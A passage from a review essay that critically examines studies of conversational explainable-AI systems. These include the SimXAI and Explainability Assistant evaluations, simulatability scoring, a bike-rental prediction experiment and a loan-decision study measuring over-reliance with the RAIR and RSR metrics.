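The parsing scores rise as the conversations get longer, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that context helps the language model work out what the user wants. The evidence is weak. With 26 questions, a single answer changes the score by almost four percentage points. Another language model, GPT-5.1, wrote the long conversations, and for some of them its instructions included the list of SimXAI's functions. Real users do not know that list and may ask for things that are not on it. Five members of the research group rated the realism of the conversations at an average of 3.75 out of 5.

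The parsing score also covers only the choice of function. If a user asked "What if it was 105?" about another feature and the layer changed BMI instead, the layer would still pass. The context test should catch that error, which is a good reason to report the scores separately.

SimXAI is more flexible than TalkToModel, but its fidelity scores show that the wording of roughly 6% to 9% of its answers did not faithfully preserve the function's output. TalkToModel largely avoids this kind of mistake because it copies the results into fixed sentence templates.

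None of the three tests checks whether the explanation method is faithful to the explained model. Suppose SHAP ranks glucose first for a patient when the classifier relied on BMI. SimXAI could pass all three tests by choosing the right function, repeating the ranking exactly and keeping track of which patient the user meant, yet its explanation would be false.

The user study would not reveal the error either, because the answer key for such questions came from the explanations. A participant who answered "glucose" would be marked correct. This does not undermine the comparison between the two versions, since both used the same explanation methods, but the 92.1% measures how well people retrieved what the system had computed. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that SimXAI does not validate the methods it calls.

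### The same explanations in a chat and on a dashboard

A conversation might be easier to use than a dashboard but still not suit a clinic. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, compared the two as ways to explain a heart disease model. They trained a small decision tree on Cleveland Clinic patient records to predict disease from 13 features, such as age, chest pain and blood pressure. It correctly classified 80% of the 60 patients they held back for testing.

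Participants could question this tree through a chat program called the Explainability Assistant or inspect it with Explainer Dashboard. Both offered SHAP attributions, counterfactual explanations and a way to see the effect of changing a feature, with the same settings. The 2022 comparison was less strict because TalkToModel selected its explanations automatically.

Five people completed the study properly: a radiotherapist and four students or trainees in medicine, public health and physiotherapy. They answered six questions with each interface, in an order that varied between participants, and three gave interviews afterwards.

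All five participants correctly reported a patient's prediction and the effect of changing one feature, whichever interface they used. The results differed most clearly when they had to name the feature that contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of the five correctly named resting blood pressure when using the chat, but all five named the feature that matters most across all patients when using the dashboard. The dashboard shows both rankings in neighboring panels, and two participants wrote that they were unsure which one the question meant.

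The chat also confused one participant about which model made the predictions. When asked to describe that model, the participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the chat. The predictions came from a small decision tree with an 80% success rate, and someone who makes this mistake may judge them by what they know about chatbots.

Participants rated the chat a median of two points higher on a five-point scale for ease of use, clarity and how well they felt they understood the system. The median difference was zero for trust and likelihood of future use. The participant with the most clinical experience rated the two interfaces equally on everything. Barbu and colleagues conclude that neither interface was clearly preferred. This fairly describes what people wanted to use, but the results for accuracy and ease lean toward the chat.

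All three interviewees wanted both the dashboard and the chat. One would put a chat panel in the dashboard, another would put charts in the chat, and the third thought each had its uses. The third also felt that a dashboard looks more professional in a clinic because it shows that its user has expertise. Participants' written comments raised problems that neither interface solves, and that can make even a fully faithful explanation awkward to use. One participant, who worked in primary care in Estonia, pointed out that family doctors there have no access to one of the model's features, the number of major heart vessels visible on fluoroscopy, an X-ray technique. The system also showed cholesterol in mg/dL, while Estonian doctors use mmol/L.

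### A language model that never sees the results

Barbu and colleagues designed the Explainability Assistant, the heart disease system, to keep patient records from its language model, which an outside company runs. The model receives only the user's questions, its own earlier function calls and descriptions of the functions. In SimXAI, by contrast, the language model reads what each function returns and then words the answer.

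If a user asks what the model predicted for patient 42 and which features contributed most, the language model writes two function calls and a sentence describing what it is about to do. The hospital's own server would run the functions and display the results in templates, without sending them to the language model.

This protects patients' data as long as users do not type it into their questions. It also prevents the language model from misreporting a result, so the fidelity errors in 6% to 9% of SimXAI's answers cannot arise in the same way. Users also see the function calls, so they can rephrase a question that the system has misunderstood.

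Because the language model does not see the output, it cannot discuss the answer. It cannot put a table into plain words, point out that a result is surprising or detect from the output that it called the wrong function. If the user looks at a ranking and asks, "What if the second one were lower?", the language model cannot identify which feature came second. One interviewee complained that the chat tended to return ranked tables when asked for the single most important factor. Barbu and colleagues do not trace this complaint to the privacy design, but a fixed template will show the same table however the user phrases the question. Many of the practitioners whom Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed wanted something like a colleague, but a language model that cannot see the results is of limited use in that role.

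The design also makes it more important to get the function call right the first time. Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 conversational turns, scoring both the choice of function and the details filled in. Gemma 4 MoE did best, with 89.8% correct. They used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which scored 86.9%, in the user study because it was more stable and easier to integrate.

The two models differed much more when a request conflicted with the earlier conversation. Gemma 4 MoE handled 87% of these cases correctly and Gemini 13%, because Gemini usually called a function when it should have asked for clarification. There were only 15 such cases, but in a clinic this error could show a doctor the wrong patient's results. When the user had not named a patient, two of the other models sometimes filled in patient 0 or patient 1 without saying so.

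### What five participants can show

Barbu and colleagues recruited ten people and discarded half of the responses because they showed signs of AI assistance or of people taking part only for the gift card. They call the study exploratory and report no significance tests. Even a unanimous preference among five people would have missed the usual significance threshold of 1 in 20, because five people with no real preference have a 1 in 16 chance of all leaning the same way.

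A study of this size is better at finding faults than at measuring how common they are. If a design flaw would trip up 30% of users, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five participants will run into it. If it would trip up only 5%, the chance falls to 23%. One participant believed that Gemini made the predictions, which is enough to show that the chat should say which model does what. But with one person in five making this mistake, a standard 95% confidence interval for how common it is runs from under 1% to over 70%.

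The dashboard result is stronger, because all five participants gave the ranking for patients in general. But each interface used a different patient, which may have contributed to the difference. In another pair of questions meant to be parallel, the chat question was about the model and the dashboard question was about the dataset, so those scores are hard to compare.

The interviews have similar limits. All three interviewees wanted a combined tool, which makes it worth building. But it is easy to ask for both tools in one, and the result might be more cluttered than either of its parts. Barbu and colleagues say someone would have to build and test it.

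### Adding charts and medical evidence

Samimi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) had already combined a dashboard with a chat in *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction*. They designed parts of the interface with nurses who specialize in diabetes care, then studied it with 30 healthcare professionals. A fine-tuned language model answers questions about the risk model, much as in TalkToModel, and a general one answers broader medical questions.

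For each feature, the system also shows the ranges that most influence the model's predictions next to the ranges found important in medical research. Samimi and colleagues added this because explanations alone often fail to persuade clinicians to accept a correct recommendation that contradicts their first impression, and may not help them spot an incorrect one. Medical evidence alone isn't enough either, because it doesn't show how the model reached its prediction.

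They report that the conversation helped participants understand the model's assessments and that the evidence encouraged them to evaluate its claims critically. Most participants said that the system helped them judge a patient's risk and make recommendations, though they wanted more personalized advice and more complete patient data. As Barbu and colleagues point out, the study did not compare the system with a dashboard offering the same explanations, so it cannot show how much the conversation contributed.

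An explanation that matches medical research can be more plausible, but the match is not evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model. If the model has learned something medically absurd, a faithful explanation should contradict medical guidelines, and that contradiction may be the most useful thing the system can show.

### Correct answers and clinical usefulness

Slack et al. and Nguyen et al. counted a dialogue as successful if the participant found the correct answer to a question the researchers had chosen. This criterion is easy to score and allows a precise comparison between two systems. It also fits some real purposes, such as a developer's need to know how many patients the model wrongly labels as diabetic. In Leake's terms, however, it leaves out the purpose for which someone would want the answer.

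Barbu and colleagues also scored answers, but they gave more weight to whether people with healthcare training could imagine using the tool at work. Samimi and colleagues asked whether theirs helped professionals assess and advise patients. These questions are closer to what a clinic needs to know, and they uncovered matters that a retrieval test would miss, such as the cholesterol units. The answers are harder to trust, though, because they depend largely on what people say about a tool after using it briefly. Good scores also don't guarantee that people will want to use a tool. TalkToModel's machine-learning professionals were far more accurate with the chat, but only about half of them expected to choose it again.

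A doctor who asks why a model predicts heart disease usually has to decide whether to order another test. To test whether the dialogue helps with this decision, researchers would have to show clinicians cases with known diagnoses, including some the model gets wrong, and compare their decisions with and without the dialogue. The studies of TalkToModel, SimXAI and the Explainability Assistant did not ask anyone to make such a decision, and a participant could get full marks for reporting that the model predicts no disease in a patient who has it. The studies therefore could not detect over-reliance, in which people follow the model when it is wrong.

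## Predicting a model's answers and finding its errors

The people who tried TalkToModel, SimXAI and the Explainability Assistant could copy their answers from the explainer without learning anything about the model. To test what someone has understood, an evaluator has to ask something the explainer has not already answered.

The philosopher Douglas Walton's theory of explanation includes this step as a separate part. In an explanation dialogue, one person asks for help understanding something, and the other tries to help. The explanation succeeds only if the first person understands, and to check this the two switch to what Walton calls an examination dialogue. In the film-review dialogue, the explainee learned that "finest" turns the label negative. An examiner might then ask how the classifier will label "the finest acting in years". An explainee who has understood will say "negative",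 although nobody has told them the answer for that line.

Besides answering test questions like the one about acting, the explainee can test the explanation. Bex and Walton (2011), in *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, use arguments as evidence for explanations, so an explainee who doubts the claim about "finest" can ask what supports it.

### Acknowledgment in place of a test

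In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) studied real conversations because they thought models such as Walton's were too idealized. They collected 398 explanation dialogues and labeled the parts by hand, for example as a why-question, an explanation or a counterargument. People talked to each other in 313 of the dialogues and to a chatbot in the other 85. The human conversations came from press interviews, Reddit question sessions and US Supreme Court hearings, according to an earlier paper on the same data, *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2018).

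The dialogues contained many explanations and follow-up questions, and most of the human dialogues also contained arguments. But Madumal and colleagues did not derive an examination stage from them. In their model, the explainee's acknowledgment of the explanation takes the place of an examination. Acknowledgment is weak evidence of understanding, because people also say "I see" to be polite or to move on.

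The choice of transcripts may partly explain the missing stage. One interviewee was Malcolm Turnbull, then Australia's prime minister, who had no reason to test whether a journalist had understood him. Teachers have a reason to check understanding, as do doctors explaining how to take a drug, but the collection had no lessons or medical consultations.

Madumal and colleagues then tested their model with 14 people playing Ticket to Ride, a game about building train routes. A chat agent predicted the opponent's moves and explained its predictions, but a hidden researcher wrote its messages. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 followed the sequence that the model allows, though only the player could depart from it because the researcher was following the model. The result shows that people will go along with this kind of conversation, but not whether the players understood the predictions.

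Researchers who built explanation dialogues had seldom tested understanding either. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) set out to test it in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*. An earlier literature review led by Mindlin had selected 15 studies from a search up to February 2023 and found almost no objective tests. Most of the studies that included an evaluation asked people for their opinions or recorded what people asked about. Only one gave people a task with a measurable result, a treasure hunt with a robot that could explain its decisions. The explanations did not significantly improve performance, and fewer than a third of the participants felt the need to ask for one. None of the systems in the review could check whether a dialogue had reached its goal, and conversations often ended because the user stopped taking part, whether or not they had understood.

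### Scoring guesses about the model

Simulatability turns the examiner's question about "the finest acting in years" into a score. The evaluator shows someone n inputs and asks what the model will output for each. The score is the share of correct guesses:

S = (1/n) Σ 1[gᵢ = f(xᵢ)]

- xᵢ is one of the inputs.
- f(xᵢ) is the model's output for it.
- gᵢ is the person's guess about that output.
- 1[…] equals 1 if the guess matches the output and 0 if it does not.

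If the person takes the test before and after the explanations, the gain is S(after) − S(before). Here is an invented example with five reviews.

| Review | True label | Classifier's label | Guess before | Guess after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The best comedy of the year" | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| "The finest comedy of the year" | Positive | Negative | Positive | Negative |
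| "A tedious mess" | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| "Best avoided" | Negative | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| "Dull from start to finish" | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative |

Before the dialogue, the person matches the classifier on three reviews out of five, so S = 0.6. Afterwards they know about "finest" and match the classifier on four, so S = 0.8 and the gain is 0.2.

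The person scored 0.6 at the start without knowing anything about the classifier, because they labeled every review correctly and the classifier is right about three of the five. A high score after an explanation therefore means little until we know what the person would have scored without it.

The person's guesses also matched the true labels less often, dropping from five correct to four. This drop is acceptable because the task was to predict the classifier's outputs, including its mistakes. But someone can predict the outputs well without noticing which ones are mistakes. An evaluator can also give the test to a language model instead of a person, which is cheaper but measures what the language model works out.

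Mindlin and colleagues report that Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal compared several explanation methods with a before-and-after test and found no clear trend of improvement across all of them. Even combining methods did not significantly improve people's predictions. Because those explanations were fixed, Mindlin and colleagues wanted to know whether people would learn more if they could choose what to ask.

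### Asking questions or reading a report

Mindlin and colleagues first tried their experiment on 80 computer science students, with the same kind of diabetes data that TalkToModel used. The students struggled with the medical terms and couldn't remember the numerical thresholds. For the main study, the researchers switched to a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year from familiar features such as age and occupation. They recruited 200 people online, most of whom knew little about machine learning, and took them through three phases:

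1. In the initial test, participants judged the incomes of ten people without seeing the model's predictions.
2. In the learning phase, they studied ten more cases. For each one they made a guess, saw the model's prediction and its explanations, and then predicted the model's output for a slightly altered version of the same case.
3. In the final test, they returned to the original ten people and predicted what the model would say about each, without any help.

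Half of the participants got every explanation at once in a written report. The others saw a list of questions next to a chat window and clicked on a question to get its answer. Both groups could see the same explanations, including the most important features, counterfactual explanations and the effect of changing only one feature. Nobody typed a question, so misinterpreted questions could not affect the results. The experiment therefore tests the benefit of choosing which questions to ask, which is only part of what a conversation offers.

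The two groups did about equally well on the initial test (p = 0.39). On the final test, the chat group did significantly better (p = 0.004). Mindlin and colleagues do not report the effect size, but it can be calculated from their test statistic. Across all possible pairings of the 53 chat users and 54 report readers they analyzed, the chat user had the higher score about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This is a moderate advantage, and the two groups' scores overlapped considerably.

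The chat users did not feel that they had understood more, and they were no more confident in their final predictions, so a study that relied on self-reports would have missed the effect. The groups also did equally well at predicting the altered cases during the learning phase, when the explanations were fresh. The effect may arise because people remember an answer better if they had to decide to ask for it. Mindlin and colleagues similarly suggest that choosing questions makes people think harder about the explanations.

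The figures exclude 93 of the 200 participants. Some had not finished or had failed attention checks. Others had justified their final answers with "Work Life Balance", a random feature that the researchers added as a trap and the explanations always described as least important. Someone who relied on it may have been careless, or may have tried and failed to understand the explanations. Excluding people who tried and failed removes some of the failures that the experiment was supposed to measure, and one format may have produced more of them than the other.

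The design also can't show how much either group gained. Mindlin and colleagues scored the initial test against people's true incomes and the final test against the model's predictions, so the difference between the two scores is not S(after) − S(before). This mismatch does not affect the comparison between the groups. The cases in the learning phase were altered versions of the ten in the tests, so it is unclear how well participants could have predicted the model's output for people very different from those ten.

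Within the chat group, Mindlin and colleagues compared the 15 best and 15 worst scorers. The best asked more questions. They typically began by asking which features were most important and then what would happen if one of those features changed, while the worst more often started by asking about a single change. Asking about individual features correlated with understanding (r = 0.51), although the study's preprint had reported no significant correlation. Even if the correlation is real, it may arise because keen participants both ask more questions and learn more.

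The best and worst scorers both rated explanations of single changes as the least useful, even though the best scorers had used them heavily. If the explainer's developers had relied on these ratings, they might have removed the questions that the most successful participants asked.

### InterroLang's smaller test

Feldhus and colleagues had tested simulatability a year earlier with InterroLang, the system for questioning text classifiers. Six people each received nine texts and had to guess which label the model had given each one. They saw explanations one at a time in random order, and after each explanation they could guess or ask for another. On average they looked at about four explanations.

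| Explanation seen | Correct guesses | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text justification | 95% | 68% |
| Important words | 91% | 83% |
| Important sentences | 90% | 60% |
| Similar examples | 88% | 62% |
| Counterfactual explanation | 85% | 25% |
| Adversarial example (a small change that fools the model) | 84% | 56% |

Four of the six participants were authors of the paper, and the other two were students who had already rated the system. People who built the explainer know what its explanations look like when the model goes wrong, so their scores may be much higher than a newcomer's.

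There was also no condition without explanations. The yes/no model was right about 72% of the time and the hate-speech model about 81%. A person who knew every correct answer and always guessed that the model would give it would be right at those same rates without any explanation, as in the example with the five reviews. Scores between 84% and 95% are higher than that, but by a much smaller margin than over a coin toss.

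The differences between the rows are hard to interpret because people usually made a single guess after seeing several explanations. If someone saw a counterfactual explanation, a free-text justification and a list of important words, their guess counted toward all three rows. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that a dialogue allows more reliable predictions than a single explanation. But they did not assign anyone to receive just one explanation, and participants decided when to stop.

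Helpfulness ratings can be misleading. When participants rated a counterfactual explanation as helpful, they guessed the model's answer correctly 80% of the time, compared with 85% for counterfactuals overall. Feldhus and colleagues also found cases in which the explanations created false trust and led people to predict the wrong label. The study collected at most 54 guesses, so these results point to possible problems but can't reliably show how large or common they are.

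### A deliberately weakened model

In both of these experiments, a participant could do well by correctly predicting the model's output even when that output was wrong. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked whether people can notice that a model is wrong and do better themselves. Their model predicts how many bicycles people will rent in a given hour from features such as the weather, the season and the time of day. They chose this subject because laypeople know roughly what affects cycling.

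The model is an Explainable Boosting Machine, which calculates a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up. In an invented example, it starts from 190 rentals on a windy evening and adds 150 for the hour, 40 for the temperature and 60 for the wind, giving 440. A dashboard plots each feature's contribution, so the user sees the numbers that the model actually adds. Faithfulness is much less of a concern here than with LIME or SHAP, which explain a model from outside.

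Kruschel and colleagues weakened the model by training it on only a small random part of the data. This raised its mean absolute error, the average difference between its predictions and the true number of rentals, from about 80 to about 130. The weakened model also produced some implausible patterns, such as higher predicted demand in strong winds. The researchers used a version trained on all the data to identify where the weakened model was most wrong.

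They recruited 42 people with decision-making experience in fields such as marketing and operations. Everyone used the same dashboard but had different help in reading it. One group could question a chat assistant, built on an OpenAI language model, that had access to the bike-rental model. The other group had a fixed set of written questions and answers on topics people had often asked about in earlier trials.

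In the learning phase, participants made 16 predictions with the help of the model's predictions and plots. The weak model was accurate for eight of these cases and poor for the other eight. After each case, participants learned how far off they and the model had been. They then predicted a new set of similar cases, this time for money and without feedback or the model's help. Finally, they answered eight multiple-choice questions about how the model worked and eight about where it failed. For example, they might have to identify the range of wind speeds in which the model makes a substantial error.

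| Measure | Chat | Written guidance | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error in rentals (lower is better) | 100.73 | 97.87 | 120.56 for the weak model |
| Questions about how the model works | 50% correct | 47% correct | 20% by chance |
| Questions about where it fails | 34% correct | 31% correct | 17% by chance |

The participants' average error was 99.31, about 18% below the model's 120.56, a highly significant improvement. (Kruschel and colleagues give the model's error as about 130 in their description of it and do not explain the difference.) Participants also beat chance on both sets of questions, but they got about half of the questions about the model's workings wrong and two-thirds of those about its failures.

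The chat made no significant difference to any of the three measures. For prediction error, the 95% confidence interval runs from an advantage of about 10 rentals for the chat to a disadvantage of about 15. An advantage of 10 would be nearly half of the improvement that people made on the model. Kruschel and colleagues would not expect the results to change much even with many more participants, because the observed differences were so small, but this interval is too wide to justify their confidence.

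Participants may also have made little use of the chat. Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge that engagement was modest and suggest that the task may have been too easy to prompt many questions, or that participants may have learned enough from the plots alone.

The result is compatible with that of Mindlin and colleagues, who compared letting people choose questions with giving them every explanation at once. A reader of written questions and answers can go straight to the entry they need. So if the benefit comes from choosing what to ask, Kruschel and colleagues' written guidance already offered much of it.

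### Why the explanations can't take the credit

The study cannot show whether the explanations helped people beat the model, because every participant saw them. Participants also had at least three other ways to improve on the model's predictions.

Participants received feedback, so after several cases in which the model guessed too high on windy days, they could learn to lower its predictions without looking at any plots. The researchers had told everyone that the model was imperfect, and it was badly wrong on half of the practice cases.

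They also knew something about cycling. Few people need a plot to tell them that a gale discourages it.

Finally, participants could average the model's prediction with their own guess. Suppose the true number of rentals on that windy evening was 350. The model predicts 440, which is 90 too high, and a participant guesses 280, which is 70 too low. The average is 360, only 10 too high. A participant who studied the plots and subtracted the suspicious 60 for wind would have predicted 380, which is 30 too high. Averaging does not always work this well, but it requires no understanding of the model and can reduce the error whenever one guess is too high and the other too low.

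Separating these influences would require a group that gets the predictions and the feedback without the plots or any assistance. If this group's error also fell to about 99, the explanations would have added nothing to accuracy. If it stayed near 120, the improvement would be due to the plots or the help in reading them. Another group with the plots but no assistance would show which of the two mattered. Kruschel and colleagues plan a larger study that varies the plots, the assistance and the feedback separately.

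The multiple-choice questions are somewhat better evidence that people learned from the plots, because the correct answers depend on what this particular model does. But people could score above chance without seeing the plots, because even a weak model gets many things right that they could guess from common sense, such as higher demand in warm weather. Kruschel and colleagues accept that their questions do not fully separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of cycling. Here too, the right baseline is the score of a group without the plots.

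### Locating a fault

For repairing a model, the questions about where it fails are more useful than a simulatability score. Someone who can predict that the model will output 440 on a windy evening tells its developer nothing new, because the developer can run the model and get the same number.

Someone who says the model predicts too many rentals in strong winds is using knowledge from outside the model. The developer can compare its predictions for windy hours with the actual rentals. If the complaint is right, the developer can collect more data from windy hours or flatten the wind curve. Unlike a correction to a single prediction, the complaint also covers every windy hour, including those nobody has looked at yet.

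A developer who acted on one participant's answer would look in the wrong place about two times out of three, and might damage a part of the model that worked. Pooling the answers could help. If 14 of the 42 participants chose the right range and the rest were spread evenly over the other five options, each wrong range would get only five or six votes. But if most participants chose the same wrong range, it would win the vote. Kruschel and colleagues do not report how the wrong answers were distributed.

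They could mark the answers only because they had a better model to compare with, trained on the full data. A developer with such a model would use it instead of the weak one. Human reports are most valuable when no better model exists, and then the developer has to check them against actual rentals. The comparison model also has an average error of about 80, so the weak model may not be furthest from the truth in the range where the two models differ most.

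The study's participants corrected the model's predictions in their own answers, but nobody changed the model, so the next person to use it would see the same inflated figure for a windy evening. To test whether the participants' answers could improve the model, researchers would have to change it in the ranges that participants named and measure its error again in both calm and windy hours.

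## Loan decisions: better understanding and more over-reliance

Knowing where a model goes wrong doesn't help people much if they follow it anyway. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested how people use explanations from explainable AI (XAI) when making decisions. They asked 306 people to decide whether loan applicants were creditworthy, with help from a model that was sometimes wrong. According to their abstract, a chat gave people a better understanding of the model than a dashboard did, and more trust in it. But users of both relied on the model too much, and a chat run by a language model made this worse. Their data support the claims about over-reliance much better than those about understanding and trust.

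### Ten applications and five groups

Each participant saw ten loan applications with 11 features, such as income, loan amount and credit history. They first decided on their own, then saw the model's prediction and could change their decision. In a pilot study, 20 people working without the model got about 60% right. He et al. chose the ten applications so that the model got seven right. The model was therefore more accurate than a typical participant, but not accurate enough to follow blindly.

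Everyone saw the predictions, and the five groups differed in how they could explore the reasons for them:

- 61 people got no explanations.
- 61 used a dashboard with five explanation methods, including SHAP attributions, counterfactual explanations and a tool for changing an applicant's details.
- 62 used a chat that offered the same explanations through buttons and menus.
- 61 used a version of this chat that also compared the explanations with the features they had said mattered most to their own decision.
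- 61 typed questions to a chat run by GPT-4, which picked from the same methods and put the results into its own words.

The GPT-4 group was a follow-up, and the researchers had preregistered only the other four.

### Measuring reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that researchers have not settled on a way to measure it. An obvious method is to count how often people accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones, but *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out that someone whose decision matches the prediction may have reached it independently.

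He and colleagues used two measures, devised by Max Schemmer and others, that avoid this problem by counting only the cases where a person's first decision differed from the model's prediction. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people accept a correction, and relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often they resist a wrong one:

RAIR = (wrong first decisions that the person changed to match a correct prediction) / (all wrong first decisions where the prediction was correct)

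RSR = (correct first decisions that the person kept despite a wrong prediction) / (all correct first decisions where the prediction was wrong)

Suppose a loan officer makes the following ten decisions. The cases are invented, but the model is right about seven of them, as in the experiment.

| Loan | Correct decision | Officer's first decision | Model's prediction | Officer's final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
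| 1 | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 2 | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| 3 | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| 4 | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| 5 | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| 6 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 7 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| 8 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 9 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| 10 | Refuse | Approve | Approve | Approve |

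On loans 2, 3, 7 and 9, the officer is wrong at first and the model is right. The officer switches to the model's answer on three of the four, so RAIR = 3/4 = 0.75. On loans 4 and 5, the officer is right at first and the model is wrong. The officer keeps the right answer only on loan 5, so RSR = 1/2 = 0.5. Perfect reliance would score 1 on both measures. The other four loans, including loan 10, where both are wrong, don't count because the officer and the model agree from the start.

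The officer makes the right final decision in seven cases out of ten. Someone who accepted every prediction would also get seven right, with an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, so accuracy alone would not distinguish an officer who catches some of the model's mistakes from one who catches none.

### More agreement, but no more accuracy

| Average score | No explanations | Dashboard | Button chat | Button chat with comparison | GPT-4 chat |
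|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that matched the model | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

All four kinds of explanation made people follow the model more, including when it was wrong. When the model contradicted a correct decision, participants stuck to their decision a little more than half the time with predictions alone, but only about one time in nine with the GPT-4 chat. This rate (RSR) was significantly lower in every explanation group than in the group without explanations, and lower with the GPT-4 chat than with the dashboard. It did not differ significantly between the GPT-4 chat and the two button chats.

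The evidence that explanations helped people accept correct predictions is weaker. Only the group with the plain button chat had a significantly higher RAIR than the group without explanations. The overall test for RAIR (p = 0.026) also missed the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that He and colleagues set because they were testing four hypotheses. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and no group averaged the 70% it would have scored by accepting every prediction.

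So the explanations changed which mistakes people made without making their decisions worse overall. How much that matters depends on why the lender employs a loan officer. If the officer is there to catch the model's errors, an RSR of 0.11 means they hardly ever catch them.

RSR depends on at most three applications per person, and everyone saw the same three, so a different set might have given quite different scores. The model also made two of the three errors with high confidence, which may make them especially hard to spot.

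Fatigue may also have contributed, because people who have worked for twice as long as they expected may accept a prediction just to finish. Participants earned £4, plus 5 pence for each correct decision, for a task that the researchers expected to take half an hour. On average, the group without explanations took 22 minutes, the dashboard group 34 and the GPT-4 group 62.

### Did the chat improve understanding?

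After the ten decisions, participants rated how well they understood the system and its important features. These ratings did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two button chats. He et al. also compared the three features each participant named as most important with SHAP's ranking. The GPT-4 group's answers matched the ranking significantly less well than those of the other three groups with explanations.

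The results for trust are similar. On one of the three trust scales, which measures how understandable and predictable the system seems, the dashboard group and both button-chat groups scored higher than people without explanations. But the chat groups did not score significantly higher than the dashboard group.

The abstract's claim that the chat improved understanding and trust therefore rests on small differences that could be due to chance, but other papers have repeated it. Kruschel and colleagues cite the experiment among the evidence that chats improve objective understanding and trust. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) credits the language-model version with higher engagement and trust. Users of that version reported slightly higher engagement, but the difference was not significant, and they tended to trust the system slightly less than dashboard users.

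### An illusion of explanatory depth?

He and colleagues suggest that the over-reliance came from an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand something. On this account, participants who read an explanation felt they understood the model, so they saw less need to check its predictions. A fluent language model would strengthen that feeling without improving their understanding.

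Consistent with this account, participants who said the explanations had improved their understanding of the features tended to have a lower RSR (r = −0.29). But participants who were generally inclined to trust automated systems also reported more understanding and had a lower RSR, so this inclination may explain some of the correlation.

An illusion also requires a gap between felt and actual understanding, and the experiment did not measure actual understanding well. Participants named the three features that had influenced *their own* decisions. An officer might know that the model relies mostly on credit history but think that income matters more for this applicant. That officer would name income and get a low score despite understanding the model. The measure partly captures whether people adopted the model's criteria, which may be why higher scores went with more agreement with the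 model (r = 0.47) and a lower RSR (r = −0.30). If it captured real understanding, then under the illusion account high scorers should resist wrong predictions better.

The GPT-4 group does not fit well either. Its users had the lowest RSR, but they did not report more trust than dashboard users, and their confidence in their final decisions rose over the first few applications and then fell. Some asked the chatbot for its opinion, such as whether it considered the applicant creditworthy. If the chatbot agreed with the model, this could have felt like a second opinion, even though the chatbot was there to explain the model's decision.

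The illusion may well be real, but this experiment can't separate it from fatigue, persuasive wording or the desire for a second opinion. A more direct test would be to ask people how well they understand the model, have them predict its output for new applicants, and then ask again. In another approach, described in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants looked at one explanation of an applicant's score for two minutes and answered four questions, such as what he could change to get a score of 50. The explanation answered only some of them. After a conversation with an explainer, participants said which questions the original explanation could answer. Anyone who names too many has read more into the explanation than it contains.

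### Why predicting a model is different from deciding with it

A simulatability test would show whether people understood the model, but not whether they would use that understanding to make a decision. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared simulatability tests with decision tasks. They showed people photographs of 24 plates of food and asked about the fat content. A simulated AI, which was correct for 75% of the plates, gave two types of explanation. One showed four similar plates with known fat content, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognized.

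In one experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and most of them saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Correct | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred this type | 62% | 38% |
| **Judging the fat content** | | |
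| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred this type | 37% | 63% |

The prediction task did not show that one explanation would be much better at helping people catch errors. Preferences also reversed between the tasks, and people making real decisions preferred the explanation that helped them catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. A developer would have had no reason to choose either explanation based on the prediction scores, and would have chosen the worse one by asking the decision-makers which they preferred. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

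The researchers attribute this to mental effort. People have to read an explanation to predict an AI's answer from it. But someone judging a plate of food can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation, and is more likely to do so if the explanation is hard to process. Participants in the prediction task had found the ingredient lists more demanding than the similar plates. When 11 other people did the decision task while thinking aloud, most of them preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction task had. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay more attention.

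This could help explain the loan results. In the chats, He and colleagues made participants open at least two kinds of explanation for each application, but could not make them compare the explanations with the applicant's file. A well-written summary from GPT-4 may leave participants even less to work out for themselves. Effort is probably not the only factor. In the food experiment, people with explanations got 74% of their answers right, compared with 68% for people who saw only recommendations, so explanations can improve decisions even when people are free to ignore them.

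### Similar results, and an exception

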